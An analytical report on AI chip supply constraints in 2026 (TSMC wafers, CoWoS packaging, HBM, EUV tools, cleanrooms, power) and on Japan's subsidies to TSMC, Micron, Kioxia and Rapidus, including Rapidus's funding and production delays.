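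TSMC spent $15.7 billion in the second quarter and $13.8 billion in the third. Its spending in the first and fourth quarters must total more than $30 billion to reach the bottom of its guidance range. It did not change the guidance in October. For 2027, 张 cites an average analyst forecast of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. TSMC has given no figure for that year.

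In July the company pledged another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its total there to $265 billion. Wei said this would probably pay for four or more additional fabs, including packaging plants, but gave no schedule because the pace depends on the market. The annual budget is a much better guide to near-term output than this pledge.

Reports of TSMC's October earnings call differ on how many projects are under way. SETN's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* and the summary by 张 both give nearly 25 worldwide, but the translated transcript below 张's summary gives nearly 20. The lower number better fits TSMC's plans for 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six plants abroad, a total of 18 or 19. The higher number may include other kinds of projects.

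Four of these fabs will add 3nm wafers:

| 3nm fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, extra fab announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5nm machines to 3nm in Taiwan, which adds 3nm capacity without a new building. It expects annual capacity for the 2nm family to more than double in 2027. Wei said in July that growth would exceed the company's earlier plans of 70% a year at 2nm and 25% a year at 3nm and 5nm combined.

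TSMC doesn't expect this to end the shortage soon. In July, Wei predicted very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, with a possible dip along the way. In October, management said that demand still exceeded supply and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026. The company is also considering sites in Texas and discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, provided TSMC runs the plant.

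### Advanced packaging

Wei's clearest statement about a shortage concerned packaging. "Our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth," he told analysts in July. He added that he welcomed EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology from Intel, because customers could then have more of TSMC's wafers packaged. Chief executives have good reason to tell investors that demand is strong but less reason to welcome a competitor's product, so his answer suggests that packaging was scarcer than logic wafers for some customers.

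AI companies compete with phone and PC makers for 3nm wafers and memory, but they face little competition from other industries for CoWoS packaging, because almost all of it goes into AI chips and similar data center processors.

The statistics site Voxbooster, citing TSMC and the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes, gives a target of 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers per month for the end of 2026, about twice the capacity of a year earlier. This figure is second-hand and only good enough for a rough calculation. If TSMC reached 130,000 and used them all for Rubin, it would need some 87,000 logic wafers per month, more than half of its entire 3nm target, and at least 300,000 wafers of memory. Doubling packaging capacity again would therefore achieve little without more logic wafers and memory, which helps explain why companies report all three as scarce at once.

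Packaging is relatively cheap to expand. Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said that packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items together get 10% to 20% of the company's 2026 capital spending, which amounts to $6 billion to $13 billion. Wei said the company moves money between wafer production and packaging as bottlenecks appear.

The supply of substrates, which sit under the finished packages, is another problem. In September, Wu (2026) reported in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* that the limit on substrates was moving from materials to the machines used to make substrates. More of Japan's insulating film would not help much if substrate makers are waiting for equipment.

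### HBM and ordinary DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM start on the same kind of wafer, so memory companies can make more of one by making less of the other. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to Huxiu. Memory companies had cut their investment in 2023 and 2024, after earlier expansions led to heavy losses. New generations of DRAM also no longer fit much more data on each wafer than the ones before.

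As a result, the prices of some types of DRAM rose by more than 600% in 2025. Forecasters expected PC sales to shrink by 11% in 2026 and smartphone sales by 13%. Voxbooster, citing TrendForce and SK hynix, lists HBM as sold out for 2026 and puts the market at $54.6 billion, 58% larger than the year before. SK hynix thinks the shortage may last until 2030.

Several observers therefore see memory as the main limit on AI. Chuang (2026) made this argument in July in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*. Profits also suggest it. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was 67.7%. If every supplier charged what buyers would pay, the owner of the scarcest input should earn the most. But Wei also said that TSMC avoids sudden price increases because it wants its customers to survive, so its margin understates how scarce its wafers are.

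The fall in phone and PC sales also suggests that much of the memory shortage has affected buyers outside AI. AI companies can pay more, and memory makers have moved wafers to HBM to serve them. Higher memory prices still hurt AI companies, because HBM is the most expensive part of their chips. If their budgets don't rise too, they buy fewer chips.

Nvidia seems to expect the memory shortage to last. *TSMC, the 'Fed of AI', Eyes Memory* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that TSMC has started planning 3D DRAM, an advanced type of memory, at Nvidia's request. TSMC was only considering this in November, and the new memory would take years to reach volume production. Established memory makers are expanding too. Goldberg counts seven large Micron memory fabs under construction, and South Korea plans to double its DRAM capacity.

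### Lithography machines and cleanrooms

Logic and memory fabs both use ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. ASML sold just under 50 in 2025. If one machine exposes 2,000 wafers a day and each 3nm wafer goes through about 20 times, the machine supports roughly 3,000 finished wafers a month. A fab with a capacity of 25,000 wafers a month would then need eight or nine machines.

On these assumptions, 50 EUV machines a year could equip up to 150,000 wafers per month of new 3nm capacity, nearly as much as TSMC's whole 3nm target. But memory companies, Intel and Samsung take some of those machines, and 2nm wafers need them too. If many companies open fabs in the same year, lithography could easily become the limit on chip output.

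TSMC's statements on equipment became more cautious during the year. In July, Huang said the company did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion. In October, management called the supply of equipment tight, though it said it had worked with suppliers well in advance. An analyst on the July call said ASML had announced the day before that it would add EUV capacity for 2028, and asked whether competitors might take the additional machines. In a year when ASML sells out, any machine that goes to a subsidized fab is unavailable to other fabs.

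Chipmakers also need cleanrooms, the dust-free halls in which fabs process wafers. A July commentary in Digitimes called cleanrooms, rather than chips, AI's real bottleneck. Construction times support that view. According to 鲍, building and qualifying a fab, a packaging line or a plant for high-end substrates takes 24 to 36 months. Suppliers began their largest expansions only after Nvidia, Broadcom and the cloud companies had signed long-term orders in late 2025 and early 2026. Most of the resulting output will therefore arrive in 2028 at the earliest.

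Cleanroom space may also be the input that governments can influence most. They can shorten the wait for land, permits and utilities, but they can't make ASML build machines faster.

### Power at data centers

Electricity limits how many chips can run rather than how many the world makes. Huxiu describes data center power as the main constraint on AI in 2024 and 2025, and chip production as the main constraint in 2026. In January, TSMC's management also said that the large cloud companies had planned their power supply five to six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were now the main bottleneck, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

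AI chips still need a lot of power. Epoch AI calculated that the chips sold by January would draw over 10 gigawatts if they all ran, not counting servers and cooling. At the same power per H100-equivalent, the 24 million H100-equivalents of 2026 would add 16 gigawatts, though newer chips use less power for the same work. In July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's total power demand at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state.

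Investors still worried about power in the autumn, along with rising interest rates and talk of slowing AI development. Asian chip stocks fell sharply on October 15, the day of TSMC's call. The company answered that it had sent teams to inspect data center sites and power supplies in the United States, and that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for both power and customers' finances. TSMC has an interest in calming investors, but it also stands to lose billions on empty fabs if it is wrong. The inspections are decent evidence that most chips made in 2026 will have power, but weaker evidence about 2028, when far more chips will need it.

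### From 2027 to 2030

Bajarin and Goldberg both expect most of the new capacity to arrive in 2028 but disagree about what happens then. Bajarin expects chip supply in 2027 to be perhaps the tightest in the industry's history, because existing plants are full and few new ones have opened. He thinks demand will still exceed supply by 5% to 10% in 2028, because video, speech and long chains of reasoning use so much computing power.

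Goldberg expects a glut. He says every chip boom of the past fifty years has ended in overcapacity, while participants insisted that this time was different. He points to the number of fabs now under construction and to double booking, in which customers facing a shortage place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the duplicates once deliveries improve. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity in memory.

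Bajarin's forecast for 2027 is the more likely of the two to be right, since it depends mainly on construction times and matches TSMC's own forecast. Very little that a government funds in December 2026 could change output in 2027, apart from packaging lines or machines for existing buildings.

Memory is the input most likely to remain scarce from 2028 to 2030. Each generation of AI chip has tended to carry more of it, and Nvidia is already looking for another supplier. SK hynix's forecast is somewhat less reliable as evidence, because fear of a long shortage helps it sign customers to long contracts. EUV machines are the next most likely input to be scarce, and a shortage of them would limit output of both logic and memory chips.

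If Goldberg is right, what buyers can afford will limit AI chip output after 2028. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that faster growth in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. In that case, subsidized fabs could still increase the number of AI chips, but only by making them cheaper.

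## What has Japan bought from TSMC, Micron and other established makers?

Japan's two largest awards to established chipmakers support the production of logic wafers at TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto and memory at Micron's plant in Hiroshima. Both were scarce in 2026, but neither project will add much output before 2029. By March 2026, Japan had paid less than half of the money set aside for fab grants. Its other awards mostly support older logic chips, flash memory and power electronics, which do little for the supply of AI chips.

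### The ¥10 trillion framework

In November 2024, the Japanese cabinet promised at least ¥10 trillion (about $63 billion) of public support for AI and semiconductors over seven years, through fiscal 2030. It hopes this will lead to more than ¥50 trillion of public and private investment over ten years. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) manages the framework. Its overview of chip policy, *半導体政策の動向* (2025), divides the total into about ¥6 trillion of grants and research contracts and at least ¥4 trillion of financial support, such as equity stakes and loan guarantees, so the total's grant equivalent is lower than its face value.

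The government set up a new account for the framework inside its special budget for energy policy. The money comes from the general budget, older industrial funds, the state's investment account and bonds, including those that fund Japan's green transition. Because the account is tied to energy policy, some support for older chip types that don't save energy has to come from elsewhere.

Parliament approves the money one budget at a time. A METI budget table from April 2026 shows ¥3.29 trillion so far, about a third of the amount promised. That figure includes the fiscal 2026 budget, which was still a draft.

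| Purpose | Budgeted (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| Research on chips, communications and AI, including contracts with Rapidus | 1,981 |
| Grants for advanced fabs | 471 |
| AI models for robots and other machines | 387 |
| Equity in Rapidus | 250 |
| Facilities for chip design and manufacturing | 131 |
| Other chip research | 67 |

Rapidus, a new company developing 2nm chips, gets much of the research money and all of the equity. The ¥471 billion for fabs is the only item that mainly pays established companies to build factories.

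Japan was subsidizing fabs before the framework existed. Four supplementary budgets, from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, put ¥2.17 trillion into a fund for advanced fabs. Only the fiscal 2024 contribution, the same ¥471 billion, counts toward the ¥10 trillion. NEDO, the state agency that pays the grants, had spent ¥831 billion, or 38% of the fund, by the end of March 2026. It has budgeted another ¥579 billion for fiscal 2026 and ¥755 billion for the following three years.

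By the end of March 2024, NEDO had spent ¥349 billion from the fab fund. News reports often describe budgeted money as already paid. Fortune (2024), for example, wrote in February 2024 that Japan had paid trillions of yen to bring companies such as TSMC, Samsung and Micron to the country.

METI has promised almost all of the fund's money. It has certified seven fab plans, with maximum awards totaling ¥2.16 trillion. The table includes the changes to TSMC's plans that METI approved in October 2026.

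| Certified plan | Main product | Maximum award (billion yen) | Wafers per month | First shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Kumamoto 1 (2022) | 22/28nm logic | 476 | 45,000 (originally 55,000) | December 2024 |
| Kioxia (2022) | Flash memory | 93 | 105,000 | February 2023 |
| Micron (2022) | DRAM | 46 | 40,000 | Mid-2023 |
| Micron (2023) | DRAM made with EUV | 167 | 40,000 | Winter 2025–26 |
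| Kioxia (2024) | Flash memory | 150 | 85,000 | September 2025 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto 2 (2024) | 3nm logic (originally 6nm and 12nm) | 732 under the original plan | 6,000 in the first phase (originally 48,000) | Production from December 2028 |
| Micron (2025) | Next-generation DRAM | 500 | 40,000 | Mid-2028 |

A larger award to TSMC would therefore need new money. At the end of August 2026, METI requested a record ¥7.8 trillion for fiscal 2027, according to The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026). The request covers the whole ministry, including other strategic industries, so it is a poor guide to how much chipmakers will get. It also reflects new rules on how ministries submit proposals. Verdict reported that METI's fiscal 2026 budget was ¥3.07 trillion, including about ¥1.23 trillion for chips and AI. The chip and AI portion was nearly four times the previous year's,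 partly because of a change in budgeting. Digital Watch's *New budget signals Japan's move to steady tech investment* explains that the government was moving this support from supplementary budgets into regular ones to give companies more certainty.

### How a fab wins support

Japan makes the grants under a 2020 law on 5G phone networks, which parliament amended to cover chip factories from March 2022. A company submits a plan to METI, which certifies it and sets a maximum award. The company then applies to NEDO for the grant. METI can certify a logic fab if the closest wires above the transistors in its chips are at most 100 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre. This limit is loose enough to include the 28nm node, which was already more than ten years old when METI certified the first Kumamoto fab.

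NEDO may pay up to half of the eligible costs, at a rate that METI chooses. NEDO's grant rules count buildings, machines, maintenance and supplies as eligible but exclude wages and travel. Akira Amari, then a leader of the ruling party's group on semiconductors, told The Japan Times (2023) that a third was the norm and that the half promised for TSMC's first fab was unusually large. METI's figures support this, since all five awards to Micron and Kioxia come to a third of the planned investment. TSMC's second fab got a somewhat larger share, about 39% of the supported investment at early 2026 exchange rates.

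Besides grants, companies can ask for an interest subsidy or a two-step loan, in which the state lends to a bank and the bank lends to the company. TSMC requested all three in its plans for both Kumamoto fabs. The maximum awards include only the grants.

NEDO normally pays after checking what a company has spent, and it limits the payment for each fiscal year. The company therefore has to finance much of the construction first, and a delay in building also delays the subsidy. NEDO can pay in advance when it considers this necessary.

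In return, the company plans to keep the fab in production for at least ten years. It reports to NEDO every year and needs permission to sell or mortgage subsidized machines during a set period. If the company breaks the rules, for example by using the machines for something else, NEDO can cancel the grant and demand repayment, plus 10.95% a year from the day NEDO paid the money.

The promises about supply in a shortage are much weaker. Under the certified plans for the first and second Kumamoto fabs, TSMC's Japanese subsidiary will run its machines harder and increase production. If the Japanese government asks, TSMC will also negotiate in good faith about supplying more chips to customers in Japan. Both promises are subject to existing contracts. They do not give Japan a fixed number of wafers or the right to take chips from another customer, and a fab that is already full cannot increase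 its production much.

METI tightened its supervision in May 2025. Outside experts now review each plan before certification and every year afterwards, and companies have to revise their plans when the market changes. NEDO also added a profit-sharing rule for grants it approves from August 2025. If a project earns a substantial profit over its lifetime, the company has to return part of it after the required years of production. Micron's 2025 award falls under the rule, so if memory stays as profitable as it was in 2026, the final cost to the state could be well below ¥500 billion. The rule does not apply to changes in older grants, so TSMC may avoid it if NEDO treats the new support for Kumamoto as such a change.

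### TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto

Both fabs belong to Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), in which TSMC planned to hold about 86.5% once all the owners had invested in the second fab. Sony was to hold 6%, the car-parts maker Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%. The minority owners reflect Japan's original purpose, which was to secure a reliable supply of ordinary logic chips for its electronics and car industries after they suffered badly in the 2021 chip shortage.

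The first fab cost about $8.6 billion and began shipping in December 2024. It makes chips that process signals from camera sensors, and chips for cars and industrial equipment. An earthquake hit the area in the summer of 2026, but TSMC said in early August that the fab was fully back to normal, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026).

METI approved a smaller plan for this fab on October 16, 2026. TSMC's earlier planned capacity was 55,000 wafers per month at 22/28nm and 12/16nm. It now plans 45,000 per month, all at 22/28nm. TSMC had also intended to make 12nm chips in the second fab, so it has now given up that class of chip at both sites. This suggests that it found too few customers for those chips in Japan.

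The first fab makes no logic dies for AI accelerators, which need nodes of 5nm or below. The ¥747 billion joint venture that Sony and TSMC announced in August 2026 won't make them either. It will make image sensors in Kumamoto from 2029, mainly for smartphones, according to Fukuoka Now's *Sony and TSMC establish ¥747 billion Kumamoto sensor venture*.

### The second fab's move to 3nm

Plans for the second fab have changed much more. In February 2024, METI certified a plan to make 48,000 wafers per month there at 6nm and 12nm, with first shipments in late 2027. TSMC planned to add another 15,000 wafers at 40nm without subsidy. The whole fab was to cost $13.9 billion, including $12.2 billion for the subsidized part, and METI capped its award at ¥732 billion.

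Construction started in October 2025, when TechNode (2025) still described a 6nm fab. It put the subsidy for the two fabs at ¥1.2 trillion, which is the sum of the two maximum awards, not the amount paid. In December, reporters at a METI press conference asked about news that TSMC was considering 4nm instead. They said that much of the heavy machinery had disappeared from the site and that residents feared work had stopped.

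On February 5, 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that the fab would make 3nm chips. In a statement included in Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy* (2026), TSMC gave strong demand from AI as the reason. TrendForce, citing the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, reported that the investment would rise to $17 billion, or about ¥2.6 trillion. METI welcomed the change but did not immediately promise more money. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), the minister said the ministry would first ask TSMC for the exact investment amount and start date.

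METI approved the new plan on October 16. The first phase will produce 6,000 3nm wafers per month from December 2028, an eighth of the capacity supported under the old plan. Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) reports that METI attributed the reduction to the chips' higher performance. TSMC intends to add capacity later, and how much depends on further Japanese support. METI included the money for the new plan in its fiscal 2027 budget request, but the published reports give no amount.

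At the usual rates, the subsidy would be very roughly ¥870 billion (a third of ¥2.6 trillion) or ¥1 trillion (the 39% share from the original plan). Either would be more than the original ¥732 billion, but METI would have no reason to pay that much for the first phase alone. At the typical cost of a leading-edge fab, $17 billion should buy capacity for roughly 20,000 wafers per month, so the investment figure probably includes later phases.

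Other reports have given much higher capacities. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economic ministry gave the capacity as 15,000 wafers per month when it approved the 3nm plan in March. Culpium wrote of a potential 50,000. The 15,000 may describe the fab after a second phase, while 50,000 seems to be what the building could hold if TSMC filled it with machines. The best number for forecasting chip supply is 6,000, because it is the only one that METI has approved. TSMC also has an interest in making further capacity sound dependent on aid while it negotiates.

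Even 6,000 wafers a month could yield about 1.2 million Rubin AI chips a year, at 17 per wafer, if other plants supplied 21,000 memory wafers and 9,000 packaging wafers a month. But 6,000 is less than 4% of TSMC's 3nm target of 165,000 wafers a month. Because processing, packaging and testing take time, hardly any finished chips would reach customers before mid-2029.

By then, 3nm may no longer be the main node for the newest AI accelerators. In a forecast that METI presented to its advisers in April, the investment bank UBS expected 2nm products to make up 70% to 90% of Nvidia's platforms in 2028. Kumamoto's wafers could still go into older accelerators, server processors, robots or cars. Adnkronos' *TSMC to Mass-Produce 3-Nanometer Chips in Kumamoto* names AI data centers and robots as uses for 3nm chips, but the reports on METI's decision name no customers. The original plan was to sell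 mainly to companies in Japan. Making car chips in Kumamoto would help the supply of AI chips only indirectly, by freeing 3nm capacity in Taiwan for other customers.

### Micron in Hiroshima

Micron's plant in Higashihiroshima, Hiroshima prefecture, is more closely tied to AI. It is Japan's only DRAM plant, and Micron also develops and makes HBM there. METI has awarded Micron up to ¥713 billion for the plant in three rounds. The first two helped Micron introduce newer generations of DRAM, including the first it made in Japan with EUV machines. METI lists cars, medical equipment, data centers and generative AI among the uses of that DRAM.

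The third and largest award, from September 2025, covers up to ¥500 billion of a ¥1.5 trillion expansion. Micron can get another ¥36 billion for research on memory for AI in phones, cars and other devices, bringing the total to the ¥536 billion reported in SemiMedia's *Japan grants $3.6 bln to Micron for advanced memory expansion in Hiroshima* (2025). Micron began construction on July 4, 2026. The Japanese government's share of the expansion's cost is a third by METI's figures, though The Next Web (2026) reported that it was roughly half.

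The expansion will make both next-generation DRAM and HBM, and I-Connect007 describes it as the largest cleanroom expansion at the site since Micron acquired it. METI lists a capacity of 40,000 wafers per month for this award and for each of the two earlier ones. Their combined capacity is probably less than 120,000, because chipmakers often install a new generation of DRAM on existing lines. More of the third award's capacity should be new, since Micron is adding cleanroom space for it.

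The published dates for the expansion don't fit together well. METI expects the first shipments between June and August 2028, but Seo (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that production equipment will begin to arrive at the new plant only in the second half of that year. Memory wafers take months to process, so any shipments in summer 2028 would probably have to come from existing buildings. A Cabinet Secretariat summary of the Hiroshima plan puts the start of continuous production between March and May 2030, which is the safer date for expecting anything close to 40,000 wafers per month.

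If Micron used all of these wafers for HBM, they would provide enough memory for at most about 2.3 million Rubins a year, nearly twice as many as the first phase at Kumamoto could supply with logic dies. The real number will be lower because some memory dies fail and Micron can shift wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM as prices change. Still, memory is likely to stay scarce, so Hiroshima has the best chance of any Japanese project of increasing the number of finished AI chips.

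Japan also helps pay for Micron's research on HBM4E, the generation after the memory in Rubin. METI's *次々世代大容量・広帯域メモリHBM4Eの研究開発* sets targets of twice the bandwidth of Micron's HBM3E, 30% lower power use and stacks of at least twelve dies. Two Korean companies are also developing HBM4E, so AI chips would probably have similar memory without the grant, though perhaps from fewer suppliers.

The prefecture is also supporting the plant by building a pipeline that will bring 26,000 cubic metres of industrial water a day to its industrial park. The full Hiroshima plan treats Micron as the centre of a wider chip cluster. Workers may be harder to secure than water, since officials expect the region to lack about 1,600 chip workers a year by 2033.

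Kioxia's two awards, worth up to ¥243 billion in total, subsidize flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. AI data centers store training data on flash drives, but AI chips contain no flash memory, so the awards do not affect how many AI chips the world can make.

### Packaging, materials and equipment

METI also subsidizes suppliers, usually paying a third of the cost. Most of this money has gone to power chips, which control electricity in cars and industrial equipment.

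| Company | Product | Maximum award (billion yen) | Start of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohm and Toshiba | Power chips | 129.4 | 2025–2026 |
| Fuji Electric and Denso | Power chips and their wafers | 70.5 | 2026–2027 |
| Ibiden | Package substrates | 40.5 | September 2025 |
| Shinko Electric | Package substrates | 17.8 | July 2029 |
| Renesas | Microcontrollers | 15.9 | March 2025 |
| Canon | Lithography machines | 11.1 | April 2026 |

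The substrates are the most relevant to AI. Ibiden and Shinko make the type that sits under large processors, and Ibiden is a leading supplier for Nvidia's AI chips. Ibiden's subsidy is less than a tenth of that for TSMC's first fab, but it supports production of a part that every accelerator needs and that was scarce in 2026. Ibiden's new plant was due to start supplying customers in September 2025, years before the 3nm fab. Shinko's plant will open too late to help with the current shortage.

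Canon's simpler machines can't relieve the shortage of EUV lithography, because chipmakers use them for less demanding layers and some packaging steps. METI's smaller grants for resins and polishing plates help keep fabs supplied, but there is little sign that a lack of these products limited AI chip output in 2026.

In advanced packaging, Japan has mainly paid for research. METI has supported development centers where foreign chipmakers work with Japanese suppliers of materials and equipment, and it wants to extend this support to mass production. TSMC has had a packaging research center in Japan since 2021, and *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company is deepening its packaging work there. But none of the awards to established makers pays for a high-volume CoWoS line. Unless that changes, AI chips fabricated in Kumamoto will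 probably have to be packaged in Taiwan or another country.

Japan's tax credit for chip production does even less for AI, because it covers microcontrollers, power chips, image sensors and other analog chips, but not advanced logic or DRAM. It pays companies for each wafer they make and sell over ten years, for example ¥16,000 for a microcontroller wafer at 28nm to 65nm.

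## Can Rapidus become a new source of 2nm chips?

Japan has committed about ¥2.6 trillion to Rapidus, more than the maximum awards for all seven certified fab plans of TSMC, Micron and Kioxia combined. Rapidus, a young foundry that has not begun commercial production, plans to start making 2nm chips between October 2027 and March 2028, but the first will be for products such as cars and robots. On December 3, 2026, the company postponed mass production of chips for AI data centers to fiscal 2028 (which begins in April 2028) or later. No customer has publicly committed to buying either kind of chip in volume.

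### A new foundry with IBM's technology

Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022: Toyota, Denso, Sony, NTT, NEC, SoftBank, Kioxia and the bank MUFG. They put in only ¥7.3 billion between them. Japanese chipmakers had stopped developing new logic nodes more than a decade earlier, so Rapidus had to get its technology from abroad.

Most of Rapidus's 2nm technology comes from IBM, whose laboratory in Albany, New York, made the first 2nm chip in 2021. IBM Research's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan* projects 45% better performance or 75% better energy efficiency than 7nm chips. The design uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side, which reduces current leakage. Imec, a Belgian research center, contributes expertise in EUV lithography. But imec makes no chips in volume, and IBM gave up its chip factories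 in 2015, so Rapidus cannot copy a working production line from either.

Rapidus also wants to run its fab differently from TSMC's. Most fabs handle some steps, such as cleaning and heat treatment, in batches of dozens of wafers. Wafers may wait for a batch to fill, and engineers see the result only after the whole batch is done. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step. Its engineers can then measure each wafer and adjust the machine before the next one. In principle, small customers get their chips sooner and the company learns faster from its mistakes. But a machine that handles single wafers usually processes fewer per hour, so the fab needs more machines for the same output. TSMC keeps its costs down by running very large orders through very large fabs.

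Rapidus will package the chips at the same site in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to connect design support, wafer processing, packaging and testing, and share data between them. If a packaged chip fails because of a fault in the wafer, Rapidus could trace the fault without involving another company.

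### Where the money comes from

The public support takes several forms, and Rapidus has not received all of it.

| Source | Amount (billion yen) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State research funding | about 2,350 | Approved; the latest round covers fiscal 2026 |
| State equity already decided | 250 | Paid in February and June 2026 |
| Further state equity | 400 | A METI plan for fiscal 2027 to 2029 |
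| Private equity | about 170 | Mostly from a funding round in February 2026 |
| State loan guarantees | 80% of loans | A plan reported in December 2025 |

METI approved the latest round of research funding, worth ¥631.5 billion, on April 11, 2026, according to TrendForce. The money pays for developing the manufacturing process and equipping the pilot line. Its grant equivalent is close to its face value.

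In June, TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) cited the broadcaster NHK's figure of ¥2.6 trillion provided to date. This equals the approved research money plus the equity, so it seems to include research money for the rest of the fiscal year, which had begun only two months earlier. Even so, Rapidus may receive some of the money before spending it, because TrendForce links a jump in the company's short-term liabilities to advance government funding or short-term borrowing.

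The Japanese government buys Rapidus shares through the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which completed a ¥150 billion purchase in June (Chiang, 2026, *Japan injects JPY150B into Rapidus to push for 2nm production by 2027*, Digitimes). Digitimes had reported in December 2025 that the government was about to guarantee 80% of Rapidus's loans. Under those terms, the government could lose up to ¥800 billion for every ¥1 trillion that banks lend.

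On October 19, METI disclosed a plan to invest another ¥400 billion in Rapidus's equity. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026) reports that the ministry has requested ¥150 billion for fiscal 2027 and hopes for ¥150 billion the next year and ¥100 billion the year after. This would bring the state's total investment to ¥650 billion. METI aims to raise equity's share of Rapidus's funding because banks are more willing to lend when shareholders would take the first losses.

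The state has supplied nearly 60% of Rapidus's equity so far but began with only 11.5% of the votes, so private shareholders are in charge for now. James explains that the state can raise its voting share to about 60% if Rapidus gets into trouble. The state also has a golden share, which lets it veto major decisions.

Even with the planned equity, Rapidus's expected funding is only about ¥3.2 trillion. It says it needs about ¥5 trillion to reach mass production at 2nm, and more than ¥7 trillion if the next node, 1.4nm, is included. The shortfall is therefore about ¥1.8 trillion for 2nm alone and more than ¥3.8 trillion for both nodes, which is why the guarantees matter so much.

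### Technical progress

Rapidus met its early deadlines, but it has fallen behind on the steps that come between a working transistor and a product.

| Date | Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Pilot line starts | Done |
| July 2025 | First working 2nm transistors | Done |
| April 2026 | Packaging pilot line in full operation | Done |
| Summer 2026 | Stable production of on-chip memory | Reportedly missed |
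| Late 2026 | First test chips designed by customers | Due |
| Early 2027 | Design kit for standard chips | Expected |
| October 2027 to March 2028 | Production of standard chips begins | Target |
| Around 2028 | Design kit for AI data center chips | Expected |
| April 2028 or later | Mass production of AI data center chips | Postponed |
| 2029 | Production at 1.4nm | Target |

The on-chip memory, static RAM (SRAM), sits on the logic die and holds data the processor needs immediately. 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) reported on November 11 that Rapidus could not yet make usable SRAM, according to people familiar with the project. They said the company had needed stable production by the summer to stay on schedule and was now at least several months late. They also described persistent problems with dust and other particles in the cleanroom.

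SRAM is much harder to make than a few working transistors. A standard SRAM cell consists of six transistors that have to match closely, and an advanced logic chip contains hundreds of millions of cells. If a die has 300 million cells and one cell in a billion fails, about a quarter of dies have at least one bad cell. If one in 100 million fails, 95% of dies do. Chip designers include spare cells to replace bad ones, but the spares can't make up for large numbers of failures.

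Rapidus has not published a yield, and it told EconoTimes that its research details were confidential (*Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). FACTA's *ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026) cites a Jiji news agency report that slow yield improvement would push mass production into fiscal 2028. On November 13, METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, denied the reports of delay. Rapidus pointed out that a panel of outside experts appointed by a government agency had found in September that its research was making progress, though research can make progress and still miss a milestone.

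Less than three weeks after the minister's denial, Rapidus itself announced a delay, but only for some of its chips. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a report on the new schedule by the newspaper Nikkei. The delay concerns process design kits, the rules and models that customers use to design chips for a particular foundry's process. Rapidus had planned to offer both a standard kit and a high-performance kit in fiscal 2026. The high-performance kit uses more complex circuits, and Rapidus says customers' rising requirements for AI chips have slowed its development.

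This explanation is more flattering to Rapidus than the one involving SRAM, but both could be true. A design kit has to predict how memory cells will behave in the finished chip, and Rapidus can't supply reliable predictions until it can make the cells reliably. AI processors also depend heavily on SRAM, so customers' demands may have grown while Rapidus was still struggling to meet their original requirements.

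Starting with standard chips is a reasonable response. TSMC began its own 2nm production with Apple's phone chips, which have much smaller dies than AI accelerators and so are easier to make with good yield. But Faisal expects only limited volumes of standard chips in fiscal 2027, because most large orders are likely to be for high-performance chips.

Packaging has gone better. Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said in April that the pilot line was in full operation, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026). During fiscal 2026, Rapidus plans to test packages that place dies side by side, as CoWoS does, and packages that stack them, according to its announcement on Design & Reuse. It has not yet shown that it can package AI chips in volume.

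### Who will buy the chips?

The government's main argument for Rapidus is economic security, given Japan's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. Akazawa said in October that the state was ready to support the company until it could support itself financially. Rapidus adds the commercial argument that chip designers want an alternative to TSMC, and that smaller ones, which can't place huge orders, would value fast delivery. This argument is more persuasive than it was in 2022 because TSMC's 2nm lines are full through 2028.

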